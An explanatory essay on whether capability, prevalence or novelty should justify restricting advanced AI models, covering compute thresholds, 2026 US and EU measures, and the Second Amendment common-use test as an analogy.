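# Capability, prevalence and novelty as criteria for restricting advanced AI models

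## What it means to restrict a model, and the grounds for doing so

Gating an AI model means limiting who may obtain or use it. This can be anything from a two-week launch delay to an outright ban, and either a developer or a government can impose it. Companies have long kept their best models for paying customers. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, held back Claude Mythos for a different reason. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to keep it away from criminals. In June the US government issued an executive order and then imposed controls on particular models, and people have argued since about what could justify such measures. Their arguments draw on three grounds: what a model can do (capability), how many people already use it or something like it (prevalence), and how far it goes beyond what existed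 before (novelty).

### From a delayed launch to a ban

Gating takes six main forms, listed here roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

1. Staged release. The developer supplies a small group first and everybody else later. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-5.6 this way on June 26, 2026, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the first recipients as entities that the federal government had vetted; OpenAI's own statement was only that it had shared their participation with the government. The company added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".
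2. Vetted access. The developer supplies only users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and promises no general launch. Anthropic did this with Mythos under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the company gave two reasons: to reduce misuse, and to give defenders time to adapt.
3. Reduced features. The public gets a version with the most dangerous functions blocked, while a fuller version stays with a few users. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.
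4. Licensing. Nobody may release a model without official permission. The June order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, expressly creates no such requirement.
5. Export control. The government bars supply to foreigners or to particular countries. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable on June 12, 2026, and the public lost access to both.
6. Prohibition. Nobody may supply the thing at all. From December 2, 2026 the European Union bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, the ban also reaches systems that come to market without reasonable safety measures against such content.

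The ranking is rough, and the forms overlap. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the American government now licenses models in all but name. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but its argument rests on a sequence of dated events: the export controls of June 12, OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later, and press reports on July 8 that the administration had approved GPT-5.6. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its product may feel pressured to accept a "voluntary" delay.

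### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on someone keeping control of the model. A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send requests and get answers, so the developer can refuse a customer, block a type of request or switch the model off.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the file of numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The developer cannot reach those copies, so a later decision to restrict the model does not affect them. Safeguards inside the model may not last. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models while they are in use and finds that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes controls within the model, although controls on outside platforms can persist.

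Vetted access and reduced features therefore work only while the model stays hosted. A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model itself has to act before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports, for example, that the framework the US government drew up under its June order provides for cooperation before release and places no restrictions on open models afterwards. A government can still tell its own agencies or companies not to use copies of a released model, and Axios reports that American officials were separately negotiating restrictions of this kind on Chinese models.

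Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If a government holds back a harmless hosted model, people lose some weeks or months of use, but once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can undo the release. Some evidence, such as user numbers, only exists after launch. A developer can respond to it by withdrawing a hosted model, but it comes too late for an open-weight model.

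### Three criteria, and how each can point both ways

Under a capability criterion, a restriction applies once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, regardless of how many people use it. Several developers have defined their own thresholds. Great ability can also be a reason to widen access, because a model that can break into a network can also be used to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. The June order defines systems with advanced cyber abilities as "covered frontier models", and it also directs federal officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate.

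Prevalence can count for or against restricting a model. In American arms law, a common-use test protects a weapon because many people already own it for lawful purposes, and one could extend the same protection to a model with millions of law-abiding users. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the number of registered users is one of the factors that can put a model in the category with the heaviest duties. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission, explains that some harms, such as those from a biased model, become serious when many people use the model, whether or not it is especially advanced.

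Novelty has at least three meanings, and people slide between them.

A model can be novel because it adds something that no existing tool offers. The risk it adds beyond a baseline of other available tools is called marginal risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, used Google search as its baseline and said that the models of the day offered little more on bioweapons or cyberattacks.

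A model can also be novel in that nobody has tested it enough to know what it does. US chemicals law uses this sense of novelty. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs a licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a similar rule for AI, under which models would stop being restricted as regulators became familiar with them.

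A model can also rank ahead of all others. If a competitor overtakes it, it loses that rank without becoming any safer.

Anyone who proposes to restrict "new" models has to say whether they mean models with new capabilities or models that are newly trained and largely untested. Suppose a fourth company trains a model that is as capable as three already on sale. A marginal-risk test would allow it because it adds nothing to what people could already do, but a rule against untested models would restrict it.

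The table applies the criteria to four imaginary models.

| Model | Capability | Prevalence | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, widely used | Restrict | Protect it, or add duties because of its reach | Weak ground: people know the model, and others may match it by now |
| Capable, new | Restrict | No protection yet, no extra duties yet | Restrict in all three senses, if nothing else equals it |
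| Weak, widely used | Leave alone | Protect it, or add duties because of its reach | No ground |
| Weak, new | Leave alone | No protection yet, no extra duties yet | Perhaps hold it for tests; it adds nothing and leads nobody |

A capable and widely used model is the hardest case, because its capability is a reason to restrict it and its wide use is a reason not to. A new model lacks the protection of wide use, but that is not a reason to restrict it, so any restriction must rest on another criterion.

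### Training compute as a stand-in

A criterion is the reason for restricting something. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for that reason, as a blood-alcohol limit stands in for dangerous driving. The main proxy in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week.

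Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as it stood on July 27, 2026). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

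Compute has advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small firms. But it measures risk only indirectly, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) criticized both substitutions. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in lighter rules, but its examples hold up. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Capability is also an incomplete measure of risk, because the harm a capable model does depends partly on where people deploy it and what safeguards surround it.

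The first link weakens further each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of this saving that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and the requirement shrinks by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, it is 10^26 / *g*^*t*. If *g* = 3, the requirement drops below the European threshold of 10^25 after about two years and one month, and if *g* = 60, in under seven months. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the estimates are too far apart to set a timetable for doing so.

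Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise ability as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, though fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the original computation. A model can also do better by working longer on each question, or by trying many answers and choosing among them. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with more computation during use. None of the EU, US and UK threshold regimes he examined counts computation during use.

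Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, because developers keep spending more on training. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews. US export controls from the 1990s suggest that updates may not be enough. They defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, which ordinary computers soon reached. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless.

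The better defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and to base what happens next on tests of actual ability. Transformer's article proposes the same two stages and points out that running costly danger tests on every new model would burden start-ups most. A crude compute threshold can still be useful as a first filter. It will miss some small, efficient models, which is a serious fault if those are the ones that spread most easily.

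### Ways of defining a "frontier model"

Laws that single out the most advanced systems, usually called frontier models or something similar, have to define which systems they cover. *Legal Considerations* groups the possible elements of a definition into five categories: technical inputs such as compute, capabilities, risks, how well regulators understand the model, and the setting in which people use it. Actual definitions combine these elements. Biden's order had a broad definition based on tasks that threaten security, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and used the 10^26 compute threshold as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition.

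The 10^26 threshold also served more than one criterion. The most capable models of the time had used about half that much compute or less, so no one had experience with a model above it. The threshold was therefore a proxy for novelty as much as for capability, though it could indicate novelty only until developers passed it.

Whether a rule joins its criteria with "and" or "or" affects which models it covers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. That version would have included newer models that reached the same performance with less computing. The final text covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a rule like this exempts more and more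 large models because they fall below the cost threshold.

Executive Order 14409 sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order leaves the term undefined. The government finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources represent one critic's view. That article defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which means the category changes as models improve. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US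 Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the government keeps the dangerous details of the tests secret but publishes a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face a review. This seems sensible, because companies cannot plan around a standard they have never seen, even if a test of actual ability measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does.

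### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement over the three criteria is about whether anyone can measure a model's danger before release. Developers can estimate compute in advance, but they can generally measure capability only once a model exists, and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) capture the abilities of general-purpose models poorly. Risk is even harder to measure. People who trust the tests can restrict the models that fail them and release the rest, while people who don't might hold back every new model until it has a track record, or might refuse to restrict any model because of a guess about its danger.

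People also differ over how fast a dangerous ability spreads. If other developers can match it within months, and some of them publish their weights, then restricting the first model only delays wide access by months. This weakens the case for a lasting restriction, but a short delay may still be justified because it may give hospitals and banks enough time to repair their software. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible because a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

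Rules for restricting models also differ in who bears the burden of proof. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 operations may contest its classification, but must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). For a model below that threshold, the Commission must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. US chemicals law makes the maker of a new substance wait for a licence even if nobody has shown any harm. When evidence is scarce, the side that has to produce it will usually lose, and evidence is scarcest for models that hardly anyone has used.

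## The common-use test in American constitutional law

The common-use test comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Second Amendment, which was ratified in 1791 and protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In 2008 the Court held that this is an individual right and that it covers weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes. The Court has never decided how many people must own a weapon for it to be common, or the date on which judges should count them. It may have to do so in two cases about AR-15 rifles, in which it heard argument on December 2, 2026.

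### From *Miller* to *Snope*

The phrase entered the case law in *United States v. Miller* (1939), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal law restricting the transport of short-barrelled shotguns between states. The justices had no evidence that such a gun bore any reasonable relationship to a militia, the citizen force mentioned in the Second Amendment's opening words. They observed that men called up for militia service in the eighteenth century usually had to bring their own weapons, of a kind "in common use at the time". Nobody argued the defendants' side, and the opinion left unclear whether citizens had any right to weapons outside a militia.

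The Supreme Court settled that question five to four in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). Washington, D.C. had banned handguns in the home and required owners to keep other guns disassembled or locked. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion struck down both rules and turned the remark in *Miller* into a limit on the right, under which the Amendment does not protect weapons that law-abiding citizens do not typically possess for lawful purposes. Scalia connected this limit to an old tradition of forbidding people to carry "dangerous and unusual weapons". The limit clearly did not exclude handguns, because Americans choose them for self-defence more than any other weapon, so Scalia did not need to say how it would apply to less popular weapons.

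*Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016) concerned a less popular weapon, the stun gun. Massachusetts had convicted Jaime Caetano, who carried one for protection against a violent former boyfriend. The state's highest court upheld the conviction because stun guns were not in common use in 1791, were unusual as a modern invention, and had no ready military use. In a short unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court found that all three reasons contradicted *Heller* and sent the case back. Newness alone therefore does not put a weapon outside the Amendment, but the Court did not decide whether the Amendment protects stun guns. Justice Samuel Alito would have held that it does. In a separate opinion that only Justice Clarence Thomas joined, he cited hundreds of thousands of sales, the 45 states that appeared to allow the devices, and Massachusetts's own acknowledgement that about 200,000 civilians owned one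 in 2009.

*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) changed how judges decide these cases. Appeals courts had been weighing a gun law's benefits to public safety against its burden on gun owners. Judges must now ask whether the Amendment's text covers what the person wants to do and, if so, whether the government can show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. New York could not show this for its law, which gave licences to carry a handgun in public only to people who could prove a special need. The Court added that colonial limits on handguns would not help the state even if people had thought handguns dangerous and unusual in the 1690s, since they are common today. Both sides agreed that handguns were in common use, so the justices again had no reason to explain how courts should determine that.

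*United States v. Rahimi* (2024) upheld a federal law that bars people under a domestic-violence restraining order from having guns. The Court said that a modern law must match the principles behind historical laws but need not copy any one of them. The case was about who may have a gun, and the Court did not decide which guns the Second Amendment protects.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the most direct comment on the AR-15 by a justice in this line of cases, though it has no binding force. In *Snope v. Brown* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to Maryland's ban on the rifle. Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal but wrote that the challengers had "a strong argument", because Americans own an estimated 20 to 30 million AR-15s and 41 of the 50 states allow them. He expected the Court to take up the question within a term or two. Thomas dissented, and Alito and Justice Neil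 Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case, but they needed four votes.

### What judges count

Kavanaugh counted rifles and states, while Alito in *Caetano* had counted sales, owners and states. The choice matters, and advocates tend to mix the measures. *Viramontes Could Be The Beginning Of The End For AR-15 Bans* (2026), published on the gun-rights site AmmoLand, compares 200,000 stun guns with 32 million rifles and treats the first number as a Supreme Court holding. That number came from two justices and referred to stun-gun owners. It is fairer to compare it with the number of rifle owners, which a survey reported in Bloomberg's *AR-15 Bans in Doubt After Supreme Court Questions Gun Laws* put at 26 million in 2026, still 130 times as many.

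| What is counted | Stun guns | AR-15s and similar rifles |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Hundreds of thousands sold | 20 to 30 million in Kavanaugh's estimate; over 32 million in the industry figure that AmmoLand cites |
| Owners | About 200,000 in 2009 | 16 to 24.6 million in the survey that AmmoLand cites; 26 million in Bloomberg's |
| States that allow them | 45 | 41 in 2025; Virginia has since passed a ban |
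| Actual use in self-defence | Alito gave no count | The challengers' lawyer gave no count |

Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out at the December argument that the country has roughly 275 million adults, according to The Post Millennial's *SCOTUS considers bans on legal ownership of AR-15 after oral arguments*. By the survey's estimate, fewer than one in ten of them owns one of these rifles. She also said that the states with bans hold a third of the population. Counting states instead gives Wyoming as much weight as California, and the count changes whenever a legislature passes or repeals a ban.

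The two sides disagree most sharply over the last row of the table. Sotomayor asked how many people had used the rifles in proven incidents of self-defence. Peter Patterson, the challengers' lawyer, had answered a broader question about use with a figure of 80 to 90 percent of owners. That figure can only describe people who keep a rifle for defence, since far fewer than 20 million Americans have fired one at an attacker. Cook County, which defends its ban in one of the cases, argues that people do not commonly use AR-15s for self-defence at all. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, took the owners' side in *Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs v. Attorney General* (2026). Its majority reasoned that the Amendment protects a right to "keep" arms, that to keep means to possess, and that hunting counts as a lawful purpose along with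 self-defence. This reading fits the text better than a count of shootings would, since people can keep a rifle for defence without ever firing it. It also makes the test very easy to pass for anything that people buy in large numbers, even if they rarely use it.

Judges must also decide how wide a class of weapons to count. The trial judge in New Jersey ruled only on Colt's AR-15. The Third Circuit widened the class to all semi-automatic rifles, which fire one round for each pull of the trigger, because the record showed that the banned models were largely interchangeable. It refused to rule on pistols and shotguns, for lack of evidence. Any weapon can be counted as common if the class is wide enough, or as uncommon if it is narrow enough, and none of the Supreme Court's opinions explains how to choose the class.

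The number in civilian hands cannot be the whole test, as the case of machine guns shows. A 1986 federal law barred civilians from buying newly made ones, but older registered guns remain lawful to own. In *Hollis v. Lynch* (2016), another federal appeals court put their number at about 176,000, close to the 200,000 stun-gun owners that Alito considered enough. Yet Scalia's opinion in *Heller* assumed that governments may ban the M-16, the army's automatic rifle. Some other factor must distinguish machine guns from stun guns, and the obvious candidate is how dangerous each one is.

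### Who has to prove it

Under *Bruen*, a person who challenges a law must first show that the Second Amendment's text covers the conduct, and the government must then show that the law fits the historical tradition. If common use belongs to the first step, the challenger must prove that a weapon is in common use before the government has to justify the law, but if it belongs to the second, the government must prove that the weapon is not in common use.

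The appeals courts disagree about whether common use belongs at the first or second step of the test. According to the Third Circuit's survey, the Fourth and Tenth Circuits put it at the first step and the Sixth at the second, while several others have assumed an answer or declined to give one. The Third Circuit chose the second step. Its majority noted that the Second Amendment does not contain the words "common use" and that *Heller* had defined "arms" as any weapon of offence. It also relied on *Wolford v. Lopez*, a decision of June 25, 2026 in which the Supreme Court again defined arms broadly, as weapons that people customarily use for attack or defence. Because that definition covers all such weapons, it cannot be limited to popular ones.

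Thomas had argued the same in his *Snope* dissent, writing that the Fourth Circuit, which upheld Maryland's ban, had wrongly made gun owners prove that AR-15s fall outside the historical exceptions to the right. The burden of proof mattered in New Jersey, where the trial court found about 24 million AR-15s and similar rifles in circulation and the state, which offered no figures of its own, lost. The burden matters much less for a weapon that has just come on the market, because a government can easily show that almost nobody owns it. The case then depends on whether the weapon is also dangerous and whether rarity should count against it at all.

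### "Dangerous and unusual"

*Heller* allows bans on "dangerous and unusual weapons", and courts have disagreed about the word "and". Alito wrote in *Caetano* that a government may not ban a weapon unless it is both. On this reading, a government may not ban a weapon that millions of people own, however dangerous it is, because it is not unusual. Thomas adopted Alito's sentence in *Snope*, and the Third Circuit reached the same result by reasoning that a weapon in common use for lawful purposes cannot be "dangerous and unusual". The Supreme Court has never adopted Alito's sentence in a majority opinion.

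Defenders of the bans read "dangerous and unusual" as a single idea, "unusually dangerous". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, used those words when it upheld the state's laws in *Nat'l Ass'n for Gun Rights v. Lamont* (2025). It found a tradition of restricting weapons whose destructive power is out of proportion to individual self-defence, and noted that Connecticut still lets people buy many other guns. Some historical evidence supports the defenders. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans* points out that William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whom Scalia cited for the tradition, had written "dangerous *or* unusual". If "or" is right, danger alone could be enough to justify restricting a weapon.

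Dangerousness alone cannot be quite enough to justify a ban, because all guns are dangerous. Justice Amy Coney Barrett told Elizabeth Prelogar, the lawyer for Connecticut and Cook County, that everything Prelogar had said about AR-15s seemed to apply equally to semi-automatic handguns, which *Heller* protects. Kavanaugh had made the related point in *Snope* that criminals commit the vast majority of gun murders with handguns. Prelogar answered that the AR-15 is an outlier because it has little recoil and so can keep up a high rate of fire, readily takes large magazines, is accurate at long range, and fires rounds that pierce police body armour and cause far worse wounds than a handgun's.

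WXXI News' *In Supreme Court gun case arguments, no slam dunk for either side* (2026) reports that Gorsuch took the danger "seriously" but observed that the rifle was once unusually lethal compared with the musket, and the revolver compared with the single-shot pistol. His examples show that comparing new weapons with existing ones could classify nearly every improvement as unusually lethal when it first appears, though they do not show that all improvements are equally large.

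Under Alito's reading, none of this evidence matters once a weapon is popular. Justice Elena Kagan asked Patterson whether a state would be powerless no matter what the evidence showed about how many people AR-15s kill. He said yes, as long as Americans keep owning them in large numbers. That answer follows from his premises, but it means that a legislature that waits for evidence of harm may get it too late to use it.

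### The circularity objection

Justice Stephen Breyer raised this difficulty in his dissent in *Heller*. He wrote that the majority was deciding which regulations the Constitution permits by looking at what existing regulations permitted. By that reasoning, he argued, if Congress lifted its restrictions on machine guns and people bought them to protect their homes, the Court would have to conclude that the Second Amendment protects machine guns. And if someone invented a highly dangerous weapon that was useful for self-defence, legislatures would have to ban it before it became popular or lose the power to do so.

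Judge Frank Easterbrook, a conservative on the Seventh Circuit, took up the argument in *Friedman v. Highland Park* (2015), where his court upheld an Illinois city's ban on assault weapons and large magazines. He wrote that it would be absurd to justify banning a weapon because few people own it when few people own it because it is already banned, since a law's existence cannot make it valid. He added that the Thompson submachine gun was common in Chicago during Prohibition, but this did not exempt it from the federal restrictions of 1934.

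Under the common-use test, whether a ban is constitutional depends on whether it was passed before the weapon became popular. An early ban keeps the weapon rare, and that rarity then justifies the ban. Without an early ban, the weapon can become popular enough to make a later ban unconstitutional.

A federal ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic rifles expired in 2004, according to Education Week's *Supreme Court Seems Split on Whether Assault Weapons Bans Violate 2nd Amendment* (2026). If Congress had renewed it, Kavanaugh might have had far fewer AR-15s to cite in 2025, and the argument for protecting the rifle would have been weaker even though the rifle itself was the same.

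One reply from defenders of the test is that the objection relies on unrealistic examples. Judges on the Second and Fourth Circuits had asked what would happen if the W54, a small nuclear warhead, became popular. Thomas answered in *Snope* that no reasonable person would think to use a warhead in self-defence, so it could never become a common means of self-defence. A supporter of the test, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026), dismisses such examples as absurd and disrespectful of the Court's precedents. This reply answers the warhead example but not Breyer's machine gun example, because people might well buy machine guns to protect their homes.

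Thomas also defends the test on principle. He argues that the Constitution lets the American people decide which weapons are useful for self-defence, and that a right that depends on judges' views of its usefulness is no right at all. The Fourth Circuit had called this an "ill-conceived popularity test". Popularity is useful evidence in one respect, because millions of purchases show a lawful demand that officials may be inclined to overlook. But purchases are weak evidence about people who could not buy. In a state with an old ban, low ownership may only reflect obedience to the law. Counting ownership nationally reduces this problem, since one state's ban cannot keep a weapon rare in the other 49, but a federal ban can.

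Patterson tried to eliminate the circularity. Chief Justice John Roberts asked him whether a ban passed in 1990, before the rifles were common, would be constitutional today. Patterson said it would not, because "an arm does not have to earn the status of common use" and citizens may presumptively own weapons of every kind. Roberts replied that the common-use test then "doesn't seem to make much sense". When Roberts asked whether a thousand rifles would be enough, Patterson said that "common" refers to what people regard as appropriate for ordinary citizens. This answer avoids the first circularity, but it replaces the count with a much vaguer standard.

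Roberts's choice of year was apt, because New Jersey passed its ban in 1990. The Third Circuit described common use in one passage as use at the time of the modern restriction and in another as use in present times. It then counted the rifles in circulation now. For a law that old, the result could depend on which date the court uses, and the majority did not explain why it should be the later one.

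Some originalists, who interpret the Constitution by what its words meant at ratification, think the test protects too few weapons. They argue that a militia needs soldiers' weapons, so a rule that excludes the M-16 fails to protect the kind of arms the Amendment's opening words suggest. Scalia acknowledged the objection in *Heller* and answered that changes in modern warfare could not alter the meaning of the right. At the argument in December, Gorsuch raised a different concern. He thought counting owners was a difficult test because it would force a legislature to regulate a weapon immediately or lose the power to do so forever. But he also thought that a new feature could not by itself subject a gun to any regulation as soon as it went on sale.

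Gorsuch suggested asking instead whether a weapon is a "lineal descendant" of one that people commonly used both for self-defence and in the militia. The result would then depend on how judges trace a weapon's ancestry rather than on its sales. Patterson traced the AR-15 back to lever-action and bolt-action hunting guns, while Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described it as the civilian version of the M-16. The Second Circuit also links the two rifles, noting that the first AR-15 was an automatic weapon, which the army adopted as the M-16.

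Of these replies, only those that stop counting owners avoid the circularity. Breyer's objection therefore defeats a test based only on the number of owners, but not every rule that gives some weight to wide and lawful ownership.

### The division in the courts, December 2026

The appeals courts have given opposite answers on very similar laws. The Fourth Circuit upheld Maryland's ban in 2024. The Seventh Circuit refused in 2023 to suspend Illinois's ban while the case continued. The Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to Illinois' assault weapons ban* (2024) reported that the court found the weapons had more in common with machine guns than with the guns people use for self-defence. The court relied on that reasoning when it upheld Cook County's ordinance in 2025. The Second Circuit's ruling for Connecticut, on August 22, 2025, was preliminary, like the Illinois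 ruling. The judges assumed that the Second Amendment presumptively covers the rifles but still found the challengers unlikely to win.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result on July 17, 2026, striking down New Jersey's ban on semi-automatic rifles and its ten-round limit on magazines. Fifteen judges took part, and eight joined the main opinion in full. New Jersey law allowed a court to license a rifle if public safety required it, but the state did not dispute that nobody had ever received such a licence, and the judges treated the law as a ban.

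By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear two of the other cases, *Viramontes v. Cook County* and *Grant v. Higgins*, the second from Connecticut. Cook County's ordinance covers a long list of named rifles and any semi-automatic rifle that takes a detachable magazine and has one of five features, such as a pistol grip. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Agrees To Address the Constitutionality of 'Assault Weapon' Bans* (2026), which criticizes such laws, a rifle without those features fires the same ammunition at the same rate. The Court dismissed Cutberto Viramontes from the Cook County case on November 23, and the case is now *Khaya v. Cook County*. The county then asked the justices to drop it as moot, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Supreme Court to hear arguments over Cook County assault weapons ban* reports that they put off that decision until the argument. The Connecticut case raises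 the same question, so the Court could still answer it if it dropped the Cook County case.

Reporters covering the argument gave similar counts of the likely votes. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh seemed ready to strike down the bans, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson to uphold them. Roberts was sceptical of the common-use test. Barrett doubted both sides' ability to draw a line and looked for something short of prohibition. Bloomberg quotes her as saying that governments might be able to "regulate the heck out of" the rifles. Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Finds Reasons Why Connecticut Can't Ban AR-15s*, a hostile account from the left, reports that she and Kavanaugh mentioned limits on magazines and "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people who appear dangerous. A ruling along those lines would protect a common weapon from a ban but let states set strict conditions on its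 sale and use. The Court should decide by late June 2027.

### *Kyllo* and "general public use"

A second constitutional doctrine depends on how many people have a technology, but under this one the technology's spread reduces a right. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps in his house in Oregon. From the street they scanned the house with a thermal imager, which shows differences in heat, and saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used the result to get a search warrant and found more than a hundred plants.

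In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search and that the agents had needed a warrant for it. Scalia wrote this opinion too. Under his rule, police need a warrant to use a device that is "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could once have learned only by entering it. The rule stops requiring a warrant for thermal imaging once ordinary people routinely own thermal imagers.

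Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called this criterion perverse, because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment spreads. He also doubted that the imager met it. Manufacturers had made some ten to twelve thousand units of this model, its predecessor and a competing product, and anyone could rent one by telephone. Scalia replied by citing *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), which allowed police to look into a fenced garden from an aeroplane because private flights had become routine, and said that thermal imaging plainly was not routine. He offered no number, and he declined to reconsider whether public use should matter at all.

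## Applying a common-use test to AI systems that few people use yet

American judges developed the common-use test for weapons that people buy one at a time and keep for years. A hosted AI model can go from no users to millions in a day, and its developer may replace it within months. Anyone applying the test to AI therefore has to decide what counts as a single system and when to count its users, and these decisions largely determine whether a new system passes.

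### The case for protecting what people already use

The best argument for the test is that users know things about a product's value that regulators don't, such as how much time an AI assistant saves a translator. If hundreds of millions of people keep using a product they could drop at any time, their decisions are better evidence of its value than most studies a regulator could commission. Those decisions are much weaker evidence about harm to other people, which users have little reason to consider.

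People also come to rely on what they use. Withdrawing a model does more harm to a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around it, or to a blind man who uses it to read his post, than to people who never used it. Those who relied on it did nothing wrong and had no warning when they made their plans. Nobody relies on a model that has never had users, so reliance is a reason to treat old and new systems differently.

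The test also stops officials from banning a widely used product because of a forecast. Officials have reason to make pessimistic forecasts, because they get the blame when a product they allowed turns out badly, while hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they ban one. Once many people use the product, its critics have to explain why the harm they predicted has not occurred.

A record of safe use is stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. If people have used a system *n* times, and each use carries the same small, independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the probability of no disasters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. After a thousand safe uses, the chance per use could therefore plausibly be as high as one in 333, and after a billion, three in a billion. A billion safe uses rule out frequent harm, but at three in a billion,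 the next billion uses would bring three disasters on average, which is still a serious risk if one disaster could kill thousands of people. Most uses are also harmless by nature, so the relevant count for bioweapons or cyberattacks is how often malicious people have tried, which user totals do not measure.

Popular products have users who vote and complain, so they may need a court's protection less than a new product does, because the new product's future users don't yet know what they would lose.

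### The Second Amendment argument for AI

In 2026 the conservative blog InstaPundit recommended an essay under the title *Hey Tech Bros, the Model for Surviving on the AI Frontier is Guns*. The passage it quoted appears word for word in *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a newsletter from Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group that also invests in start-ups. The group wrote it just after the public regained access to Claude Fable 5, following 20 days without it.

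Technology companies usually defend their freedom with the First Amendment, which protects speech. Open Source Defense thinks they do so only because it is the one familiar legal argument for making the government leave them alone. The group argues that as technologies such as AI, drones, humanoid robots and biochemical research become more dangerous, "the Second Amendment is the better fit". A defender of the Second Amendment accepts that guns are dangerous, wants many people to have them anyway, and expects the good results to take care of the bad ones. The group wants people to think the same way about the rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI.

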